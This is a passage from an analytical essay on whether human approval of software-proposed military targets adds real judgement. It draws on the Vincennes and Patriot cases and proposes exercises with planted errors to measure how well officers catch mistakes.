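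Removing people from the decision might not have saved the airliner either. Software would have used the correct altitude, but local American directives classed every aircraft that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and this one was approaching the ship and not answering. An automatic system that followed the same assumption might well have fired too. Crist had the directive corrected afterwards.

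The reply is weaker when there is no more time to give. The airliner was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and Crowe accepted that no equipment could change the distance between the ship and the airfield. Against a faster missile, a ship's crew may have time only to leave an automatic defence on or switch it off. If approval were required in such a case, the crew would at best give it without real judgement, and at worst the ship would be sunk. People can still properly decide where to send the ship, how to classify unknown aircraft and when to use the automatic mode.

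For most of the targets in Iran, commanders had a choice about timing that the crew of a ship under attack does not have. The United States chose when to begin and, by Caine's account, had prepared for months. If officers had too little time to examine a building before approving a strike on it, commanders could usually have struck fewer buildings that day. That would have had military disadvantages, such as giving the enemy time to move its missiles, but commanders could choose to accept them.

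Training also has limits if the organisation teaches the wrong lesson. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force's procedures can lead its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior leaders are then at fault, not the operator. The Patriot crews were in a similar position. Their instructions, displays and drills all encouraged them to trust the software, so telling them to be more sceptical would have achieved little.

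### What evidence would settle it

Approving each strike may fail because armed forces do it badly, or it may add little however well they do it. The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases fit both explanations, since the crews had poor information and little time.

A force could test whether its officers catch bad targets by planting known mistakes among the targets that software proposes in an exercise. Suppose officers review 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and reject 60. If the 60 include 45 of the wrong proposals, the officers have caught 90 per cent of the mistakes and rejected 15 good targets. If the 60 include only three of the wrong proposals, the officers have done no better than they would by rejecting 60 at random. The rejection rate is 6 per cent in both cases, so an army that publishes only that rate reveals very little about how well its officers catch mistakes.

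The force could then give some teams twenty seconds for each proposal and others ten minutes, better imagery and more training. If the second group caught far more of the mistakes, that would support the defenders. If officers with ample time and information still missed most of them, approval would be adding little, and the force would do better to focus on limiting where and when it uses the software. Some teams should also judge the picture before they see the software's label, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. All the teams should consist of serving officers and work at both the start and the end of a long shift.

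Records from real operations would also help, because they could show how long an officer had a file open, whether the officer looked at anything beyond the summary, and what later turned out to be at the target. Fogarty's team had unusually good records, including which buttons many of the operators had pressed. But the investigators could not recover what Rogers and his air-defence adviser had done at their consoles, so they had to rely on the two men's testimony.
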